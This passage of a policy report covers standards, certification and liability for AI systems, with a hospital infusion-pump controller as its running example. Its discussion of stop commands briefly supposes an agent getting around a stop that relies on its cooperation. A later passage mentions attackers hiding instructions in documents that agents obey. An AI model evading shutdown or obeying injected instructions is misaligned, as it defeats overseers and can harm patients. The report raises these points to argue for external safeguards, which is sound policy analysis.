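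The paper gives safety thresholds for advanced AI as an example of what the like-minded governments could write. This is realistic, since countries that tolerate similar risks are more likely to agree on a limit. But setting these thresholds is the decision that most needs legitimacy, and this group has the least, because countries outside it would use the same models without having had a say.

### The EU's code of practice

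The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the EU detailed them in a code of practice instead of waiting for a standard. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. About a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others could comment on three drafts, and model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Thirteen experts wrote the final text, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The work took just over nine months and finished two months after the legal deadline.

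The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had to consider comments, but they didn't need general agreement. No national bodies voted, and a participant whose objection the chairs rejected had no appeals process like the IETF's. The Commission and a board of member states then assessed the code and found it adequate. The process was more like a regulator consulting the public on a rule than CEN and CENELEC writing a standard. It also gave holdouts less power, so Meta could refuse to sign but couldn't stop the text from being finished.

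Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can rely on the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but only a harmonised standard would give them a presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign the code must show compliance in some other way.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", meaning they could do large-scale harm. It names four such risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer defines measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, decides which tier is acceptable, and adds a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must act before going ahead, for instance by adding safeguards or withholding the model.

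Another commitment is to allocate responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The developer must also give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission's analysis appeared more than a year after the code and includes a checklist because this measure needed the most clarification. As with ASME's boiler code, much depends on later interpretation, but here a public authority publishes that interpretation openly.

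These measures borrow from other safety-critical industries, and having a named risk owner is better than having none. But that person is responsible for the model's systemic risks, and the code doesn't make anyone at the developer responsible for the combined system when a hospital connects the model to a pump.

### California, and the companies' own rules

California took a lighter approach. Senate Bill 53 (California, 2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since January 2026, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It must also describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

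The law doesn't list any standards. According to a California Assembly legislative analysis, developers only have to disclose whether and how they manage the risks. A company could therefore write that it has considered the international standards and found few of them useful. It would break the law by making a materially false statement about this or by ignoring its own framework, but not merely by choosing weak thresholds.

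The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. One patient's death from an agent's dosing error would fall far below these thresholds. The thresholds determine which risks a company has to consider, but they don't limit how likely a catastrophic incident may be.

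The law also has an unusual provision that could make voluntary guidance binding on a company that opts in. For incident reporting, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A company can then declare that it will follow that document instead, and it breaks state law if it doesn't.

Without a standard, developers are likely to fill their frameworks with practices they have worked out together. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on how developers assess and manage risks. Roberts and Ziosi report that these documents and guidance from government institutes often work like formal standards, and that this overlap is one reason companies adopt few international standards. The Forum can draw on experience that outsiders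 lack. But its members are AI developers, so a hospital can't object as a member if a test is useless on a ward.

At the White House on 29 September 2026, six companies also promised to adopt internal controls and undergo independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Someone still has to write the criteria that auditors will use.

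### Who sets the limit?

| Kind of document | Examples | What it can settle | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface protocol | Model Context Protocol | How agents exchange data and commands | Nobody; it is outside the protocol |
| Security and identity guidance | The October incident practices | How to restrict, monitor and stop an agent | Each organisation |
| Evaluation method | NIST's outline on testing | How to plan and describe a test | Whoever chooses the pass mark |
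| Risk-management framework | The EU code; frameworks under California's law | Which risks to assess, and who is responsible | The developer, with some official oversight in the EU |

None of these documents sets an acceptable level of risk for a general-purpose model. The EU code comes closest because it requires developers to commit to a limit in advance and justify it to the AI Office, but two developers could still choose different limits for the same danger.

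Some of this is unavoidable, because a committee can't state an acceptable rate of overdoses for a model that may never be used in a hospital. Whoever puts the model to a dangerous use could set that rate, but would need evidence from the developer to know whether the model meets it.

### Ten doublings in three years

The usual argument against standards for these systems is that AI moves too fast. METR's "time horizon" gives a rough measure of this speed. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

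If a committee took three years to write a standard and the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double ten times, growing by a factor of 1,024. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, so by publication they would manage tasks of about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. ISO and the IEC typically revise standards every five years, which would allow almost 17 more doublings before the next edition. The resulting figure shouldn't be taken literally, but a committee clearly couldn't base a standard on what models can do when it starts.

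The growth rate of AI time horizons is uncertain, partly because it depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over three years, that change raises projected growth from about 1,000-fold to about 5,000-fold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

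Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also argues that task lengths inside OpenAI are growing more slowly. But the argument from speed doesn't depend on the exact rate, because task lengths would still grow 32-fold in three years if doubling took twice as long as METR reports.

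How longer time horizons affect a standard depends on what the standard requires. A time horizon measured at a 50% success rate doesn't show that a model is safe, since a model that fails half the time should not set drug doses. Longer tasks matter because they undermine particular safeguards. For example, a standard might require a nurse to approve each action, which is reasonable for an agent that takes five actions in an hour. If the agent takes 5,000, the nurse will either approve them without reading them or stop using the agent.

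### Standardising what stays the same

One reply is that committees should set standards for things that don't depend on how capable the model is. HTTP, for example, dates from 1991 and now carries video calls and AI agent traffic because it never specified what web pages should contain.

Incident reports are a good candidate for a standard. Whatever a model can do, investigators will want to know which version was running, what its instructions were, which tools it had, what it did and who was hurt. Today the rules differ even on what to report. Suppose an agent misreads a doctor's note, orders ten times the right dose, and the patient dies. Under the EU code, the developer of a model with systemic risk would have to report a death linked to the model within ten days. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but an ordinary misreading probably isn't one,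 because the law covers deaths from "loss of control". It probably isn't a "control incident" under the federal guidance either, since the agent was doing its assigned job, though badly. A shared form would let investigators compare the reports they get, but it wouldn't settle which deaths developers should report to a government.

A standard for test documentation could similarly require a developer to state which version of a model it tested, how many trials it ran, what tools the model had and who did the testing. These details will still be relevant for much more capable models, even if the tests themselves are obsolete.

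A committee could agree on a general standard for stop commands that covers the message, how quickly an agent must acknowledge it, and how to pass it to any other agents working on the task. But the general standard would have to leave the safe state to a standard for the particular use, because stopping isn't always safe. An agent ordering supplies can halt, but if an agent controls a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, the pump should continue at a safe rate and call a nurse. The command should also work through something outside the model, such as a gateway that cuts off its access to the pump, because an agent capable of finding security weaknesses might get around a stop that relies on its cooperation.

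The counterargument is that a standard written too early can entrench weak practice, as happened with Wi-Fi security. The IEEE's 1997 standard for wireless networks included an encryption method called WEP. Researchers published a practical way to break it in 2001, and the IEEE had a proper replacement by 2004, but shops had already installed equipment that used WEP. In 2005 intruders got into the systems of TJX, an American retailer, through a store's WEP network, and eventually stole details of at least 45 million payment cards. The payment-card industry's security standard allowed existing WEP networks until June 2010.

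Incident reports could have a similar problem. When an attacker hides instructions in a document and the agent obeys them, the federal guidance doesn't count it as a control incident, because the agent was "instructed". That makes sense for engineers who want to separate a misbehaving agent from a hacked one. But if a committee copied the definition into a standard for hospitals, control-incident reports could omit a whole class of dangerous events, and companies would design their software to match. Documentation carries a smaller version of the same risk, because a company can fully document a test that wasn't worth running.

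The risk is lowest where a later edition can add to the old one without replacing equipment, for example by adding a question to an incident form. A standard for a pump's stop command should go through more trials before it becomes final, because changing the command later would mean changing it inside thousands of pumps.

Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal standards bodies take "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, while newer institutions write detailed specifications for the "leading edge". One of their interviewees complained that some people who write standards treat every problem as a job for ISO. The division suits the strengths of both kinds of institution, but it leaves the newest and least understood risks to groups with narrower membership, such as the Frontier Model Forum. California's law already refers to "industry-consensus best practices".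 If those practices are weak, developers could follow them for years without any standards body having agreed to them.

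## What does a certificate prove, and who checks the certifier?

A hospital that wants to buy an AI controller for its infusion pumps can't watch the developer at work, so it has to rely on someone's report. If the developer declares that it has met the requirements, the report comes from the people who know the controller best but also have the most to lose by admitting a fault. The hospital could send its own auditors, who would want an honest answer. But few hospitals employ anyone able to judge a neural network, and if 400 hospitals each sent auditors, the developer would face 400 audits of the same controller.

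In third-party certification, a specialist firm does the assessment once and every buyer can use the result. The developer normally chooses and pays that firm. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

### From the standard to the regulator

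ISO and the IEC write the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but leave the audits and certificates to private certifiers. An accreditation body checks the certifiers by reviewing their files and sending assessors to watch some of their audits. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) lists the UK Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada among these bodies, which also evaluate one another under international agreements. A regulator or customer then decides how much weight to give the certificate. Notified bodies do the assessments that EU law requires, and a national authority appoints them and can withdraw the appointment.

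Each organisation in this chain mostly checks the procedures of the one below it. An accreditation body can establish that a certifier trains its auditors and keeps proper records, but doesn't normally repeat the certifier's work. In August 2012 RINA, an accredited Italian certifier, certified a clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. A court eventually found that it was arson, but the workers had been trapped by barred windows and locked exits that an auditor could have seen.

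### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The auditor first reads the company's documents, then visits to interview staff and sample records to see whether the documents are followed. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and suppliers, and the company can leave out any if it can justify doing so. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate will cover.

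ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they need for an audit. Certifiers were already issuing certificates when it came out. Anthropic, for example, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for that standard, the British Standards Institution (BSI), a year later, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM also hold certificates. CEPA points out that the certificates don't guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

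Suppose the company behind the pump controller has a written rule that no more than 1% of the controller's dose changes may be dangerous in testing. In tests of the latest version, 0.8% were dangerous. The test report is on file, a manager has signed it, and the staff can explain the procedure. An auditor would have good grounds to record that the company follows its own rule. But if the controller adjusts the dose every five minutes, it makes 288 changes a day. At a rate of 0.8%, more than two of those would be dangerous for each patient, so the controller would be unfit for use even though the certificate was valid.

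A good auditor might ask where the 1% came from, and the company would have to show a risk assessment. But the standard contains no figure the auditor could use instead. The Certification Working Group observed that early AI management standards "lack clear direction on what to solve for", and argued that governments, not standards committees, should supply that direction. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act because of a similar problem with the standard's definition of risk.

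### Certifying the product instead

A product certifier measures the error in an infusion pump's flow, blocks the tubing to see whether the alarm sounds, and compares the results with limits in a standard. The certificate names the model tested. It proves less than many buyers assume, because the laboratory tests a few units under specified conditions, but a pump that delivers the wrong dose under those conditions will fail the test.

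Product tests show how the tested units performed, while an audit of the factory gives a reason to expect the rest to perform similarly. EU medical-device law uses both, and new rules from the European Union (2026) set separate timelines for auditing a manufacturer's quality system and for verifying its product. Arai and Jankovic, in *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, report that the Certification Working Group wants certificates that combine both checks for AI. Product testing is the difficulty, because a certifier can test a controller only against a written test with a pass mark, and most AI has no such test.

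### Who may assess themselves under the AI Act?

The AI Act doesn't send every high-risk system to an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the routes, some of which the European Union amended in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI in products under most listed EU product laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires; for an infusion pump, a notified body |
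| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment and the safe running of water and electricity supplies | The provider alone |
| AI in machinery | Follows the machinery law, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

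If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

The Act is therefore stricter about software that analyzes faces than about software that keeps a town's water safe. Its drafters chose this approach because few certifiers knew how to assess AI outside regulated products. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Until then, the authorities' main evidence about a water system may be the provider's own records. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, expects authorities to turn first to the quality management system's records when they have questions.

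Most of the harmonised standards for the Act are unfinished, which affects the two groups of listed uses differently. If the duties applied today, a company selling emotion recognition would need a notified body to assess its system. The provider of a water system would assess itself with or without the standards, but would have less guidance without them.

When a notified body is involved, it has more access than a management-system auditor. It can examine the training and test data in full and demand further evidence or tests, under provisions quoted in Blue Note Logic's list of obligations under the Act. It needs staff who can use that access. Under the Omnibus, bodies that already certify medical devices or other products may assess the AI in them, provided that authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January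 2028. Applicants must specify which kinds of AI they can assess, using a new list of codes. Images and video have their own code, while AI agents share one with other "emerging" technologies. To avoid duplication, a body can reuse documents from its earlier designations. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, BSI, which has a commercial interest in who qualifies, argued that this should not override the Act's own requirements for notified bodies.

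### Self-certifying an art installation

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a self-assessment to find out what it would reveal. They rebuilt the neural network from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes in response to the viewer's expression, captured by a webcam. The network classifies expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise. They assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

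The original documentation reported the network's accuracy, which was about 54% in the rebuilt version, compared with 25% for guessing. In their own tests, the researchers found that the network gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%, so it barely distinguished between the four emotions even when it chose correctly. The documentation also didn't mention the age, sex or race of the people in the training images, most of whom were white.

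The researchers then added data, labelled it by demographic group and built a larger network. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their threshold of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. They examined two of the catalogue's six subjects, reliability and fairness, and concluded that the system met the requirements for both.

The exercise improved the system, and it supports the case for testing products instead of only reading about them. It also shows how much discretion a self-assessor has. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 46%, but the researchers could not find more training images of this group and noted that it was not the installation's main audience. They also judged a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups acceptable. And they counted the rise in confidence as an improvement, although a network with 79% confidence and 68% accuracy is overconfident. In a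 hospital, the old network's low confidence might at least have prompted someone to check its results. An outside assessor might have accepted all three decisions, but the researchers would have had to defend them.

Autischer and colleagues don't treat the result as legal compliance, since the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and the Act requires its own assessment procedure.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

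An outside assessor helps only if it reports what it finds. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

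The existing system already had safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and reviewed them every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence. Yet auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, while independent engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Some auditors had probably taken no measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

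For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
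4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' most closely earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new one cut such false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the change didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants also responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

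The experiment introduced all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, checks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, as would higher pay if nobody checked.

The Gujarat result shows that auditors' reports can be worthless even when licences, rotation and the threat of expulsion are all in place. AI certifiers in Europe or America may be more honest, but the remedy used in Gujarat would be harder to apply to them. There, a second engineer could repeat a pollution reading, and the regulator had a numerical limit it was willing to enforce, having cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Repeating an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would show whether the first auditor had read the files properly, but to find out whether a dosing controller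 is safe, the second assessor would need to run new cases through the same version of the model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a strong regulator and detailed standards, but some of the people who check an aircraft's design are employed by its manufacturer. The FAA lets a unit of Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. The unit had about 1,500 members, overseen by about 45 FAA staff. At the start of work on the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to the unit. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation.

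MCAS, the software involved in the two crashes, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing assessed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rule against catastrophic single failures therefore didn't apply, and MCAS acted on one sensor's reading.

The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the broken sensor also set off several other warnings, which competed for the pilots' attention. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result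 catastrophic, which Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

It also failed to make sure the right people at the FAA knew how much MCAS had changed. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The FAA's flight-test staff knew, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA's engineers did not review the system in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

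In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing's delegated staff, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. But even if the FAA had kept the work, its engineers might have accepted the same assessment, because the agency's own guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react quickly. They would, however, have had a better chance of noticing that design changes had made the assessment out of date.

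Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it inside a company, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it can delegate the safety assessment. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference but had not eliminated them.

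AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, so some delegation to them is probably unavoidable. MCAS shows the risk of delegating before the design has settled. Boeing's 2016 change to MCAS would have looked small in a list of software updates, and an AI developer might also describe giving a model one more tool as a small change.

### Do certified companies do better?

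Companies with certificates often have better records, but this may be because careful companies are more likely to apply, which researchers call selection bias. Suppose certified factories have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have 5. If the certified factories already had only 3.5 before they applied, certification can account for at most 0.5 of the 2-injury difference. Researchers try to remove this bias by comparing each certified site with a similar uncertified one, before and after certification, but they can match sites only on what they can measure.

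Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel used American injury records to study OHSAS 18001, a management standard for workplace safety. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. David Levine and Toffel had earlier studied ISO 9001, the general quality standard, at Californian companies. They found that certified companies became more likely to report no injuries, but found no evidence that the total cost of injuries had changed. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and found that certified American plants reduced their toxic emissions faster than they otherwise would have.

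Voluntary programmes can also attract the wrong companies. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that had no outside audits or penalties in the early 1990s. Its members improved more slowly than companies that stayed out, perhaps because the badge was useful to polluters and required little of them.

These results are moderately encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, since they suggest that an audited management system can change what a company does. But a factory manager who wants to reduce injuries usually knows what to do, such as guarding a machine or clearing a walkway. An AI company with equally good procedures may not know how to stop its model from making a rare mistake. Even if certification didn't change how a company behaves, a buyer might still learn something from the certificate, as long as careless companies found it harder to get.

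### How long should a certificate last?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the management system, and does a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. Under the AI Act, notified bodies' certificates can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses listed in the Act. The European Commission's *Article 44* page adds that renewal requires a new assessment, and that the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate if the AI system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time.

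If a developer releases a new version every month, 48 versions could appear during a four-year certificate, and 11 or 12 between annual audits. The rules on changes therefore matter more than the certificate's fixed term. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body assesses a change and, if it approves, issues a supplement to the certificate. The body also audits the quality system periodically and can visit where the provider develops and tests its AI. The Omnibus extended this surveillance to AI in regulated products.

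A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system continues to learn in use. The FDA's change control plans take a similar approach. A provider that assesses itself has no certificate to expire, and it makes the first decision about whether a modification is substantial.

Sensible triggers for reassessing the pump controller would include retraining, a new drug, use on children when the tests covered only adults, and any serious injury. A change of the underlying model should be another trigger, but the company might not know the model has changed if it rents it over the internet. The Act now requires the company to have a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply, which could include notice of new versions.

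Strict triggers can discourage companies from fixing their systems. If every retraining led to a six-month assessment, a company that discovered a dangerous fault might leave it in place, or delay a security fix. To limit this, the certifier could run each new version through a secret set of test cases within hours. A version that passed could go out under the existing certificate, though the cases would catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought to test for.

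The transitional rules create a different incentive to avoid changes. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could sell its recruitment software in November 2027 and avoid the assessment as long as it did not significantly change the design, even if a later version would make fewer mistakes.

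## Who is liable when a compliant AI system causes harm?

A pump controller can meet every relevant standard, hold a valid certificate and still give a patient an overdose. The patient could then seek compensation from the developer that built the controller, the hospital that used it (the "deployer"), the certifier that approved it, or the standards body that wrote the requirements. A court doesn't have to accept the standards body's view of how much care was enough.

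### Two tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of them. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that heard the forecasts took shelter. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers, which few tug companies supplied at the time.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though most of the industry didn't do so either. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good measure of reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose it costs $50,000 to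 retest a pump controller after an update, and skipping the test leaves a 1 in 50 chance of $10 million in injuries. The expected harm is $200,000, so skipping the test is careless even if every competitor skips it and no standard requires it.

A consensus standard is usually better evidence of reasonable care than customary practice, because people have debated it and answered objections. But the companies that follow it often helped write it. If compliance were a full defence, they could limit their own liability by agreeing on a weak requirement.

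Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on product liability (1998), which summarizes law that many state courts follow, a product is defective if it violates a safety statute or regulation that applies to the risk, but compliance is only evidence that the product is safe. A voluntary standard can hardly protect a defendant more than a regulation does. States differ on the details. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards, though the injured person can rebut this by showing that the standards were inadequate. When a carpenter in Pennsylvania sued the manufacturer of a scaffold he had fallen through, the jury never learned that the design met industry standards. The state's supreme court upheld that exclusion in 2023 because the jury in a strict-liability case judges the product, not the manufacturer's care.

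Strict liability means that the injured person must prove that there was a defect, but not that anyone was careless. It normally applies to products, and American courts disagree about whether software is one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state law that would settle this for the most advanced AI models by classifying them as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let individuals and attorneys general sue AI developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Without such a law, an injured patient might have to prove that the developer was negligent.

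A hospital that uses the controller would usually face a negligence claim too. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after staff failed to act on signs that his cast was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider hospital accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of proper care, but not as conclusive proof. A hospital with an AI controller could show that it followed a recognised standard for staff training, and the patient could reply that nurses had complained about the controller for weeks.

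### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law can stop some of these cases before a jury hears them. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery, after the doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. Riegel sued under New York law, claiming among other things that the design was defective.

The Supreme Court ruled against Riegel by eight votes to one in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The FDA had given Medtronic's catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, and a 1976 law bars states from adding safety requirements to those the FDA has set for a device. A jury that found the approved design defective would in effect be adding such a requirement. Riegel could still have sued over a breach of the FDA's requirements, for example if Medtronic had built the catheter differently from the approved design.

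Most infusion pumps reach the market through a less demanding review than premarket approval. The company only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this clearance generally doesn't block state-law claims, because the review tests equivalence rather than safety. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

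Premarket approval would give the controller's developer strong protection from liability, while a lighter clearance would give it very little, even if the developer followed the same standards in both cases. If the FDA had approved a change control plan along with the device, an update within the plan would probably be protected too. An update outside the plan could give the patient a claim that the developer broke a federal requirement.

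### Europe's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law for products first sold or used from 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left a gap for products that went on sale that day. A correction in May 2026 changed it to "after 8 December".

The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for death, injury, and some damage to property and data. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, and national law can't cap it. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and counts AI developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

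A patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. That would be very difficult for someone who has never seen the code, so the directive helps in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
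- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of it.
- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

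The company can rebut each presumption. The recitals, which explain the articles of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), list machine learning among the reasons a case might be too difficult to prove. A patient doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that doing so would be hard.

The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties limits when these presumptions apply. According to the recitals, a product that lacks logging required by law is presumed defective. But the AI Act won't require logging for AI in medical devices until August 2028, so someone injured in 2027 could use this presumption only if another law already required the logs.

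A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just what the company knew, so the company couldn't rely on its engineers' not having read a published paper that described the fault. If the company keeps updating the product, the relevant period continues for as long as the company controls it. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product, or keep older laws that already do so.

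It is unclear how courts will apply the defence to neural networks. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This limits how far a company could rely on the argument that nobody could have predicted one strange output among billions. The company would also struggle to show that a fault was undiscoverable if a feasible test would have revealed it.

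### Does following a harmonised standard count as legal compliance?

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". On the directive's wording, a company normally couldn't use this defence just because it followed a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal.

The defence is meant for a company that had no choice under the law. The recitals require that compliance was "precisely the reason" for the defect. If a regulation ordered every controller to double the dose whenever blood pressure fell below a certain figure, and this caused an overdose, the company could use the defence. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company that found a dangerous clause in one could have met the law in another way. Most standards also set minimum requirements. EN 18286, for example, requires procedures for testing,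 which wouldn't cause an overdose or prevent the company from adding a safeguard.

The best counterargument is that the 1985 directive limited the defence to "mandatory regulations issued by the public authorities", while the new one refers only to "legal requirements". The Court of Justice has also held, in *James Elliott*, that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. But the Court recognised in the same judgment that builders could prove compliance by other means, so being part of EU law doesn't make a standard compulsory. The new directive doesn't mention harmonised standards in its articles or recitals, and the Court hasn't yet ruled on the point. The answer would be different if a law made a particular standard mandatory and the standard's text required the dangerous design.

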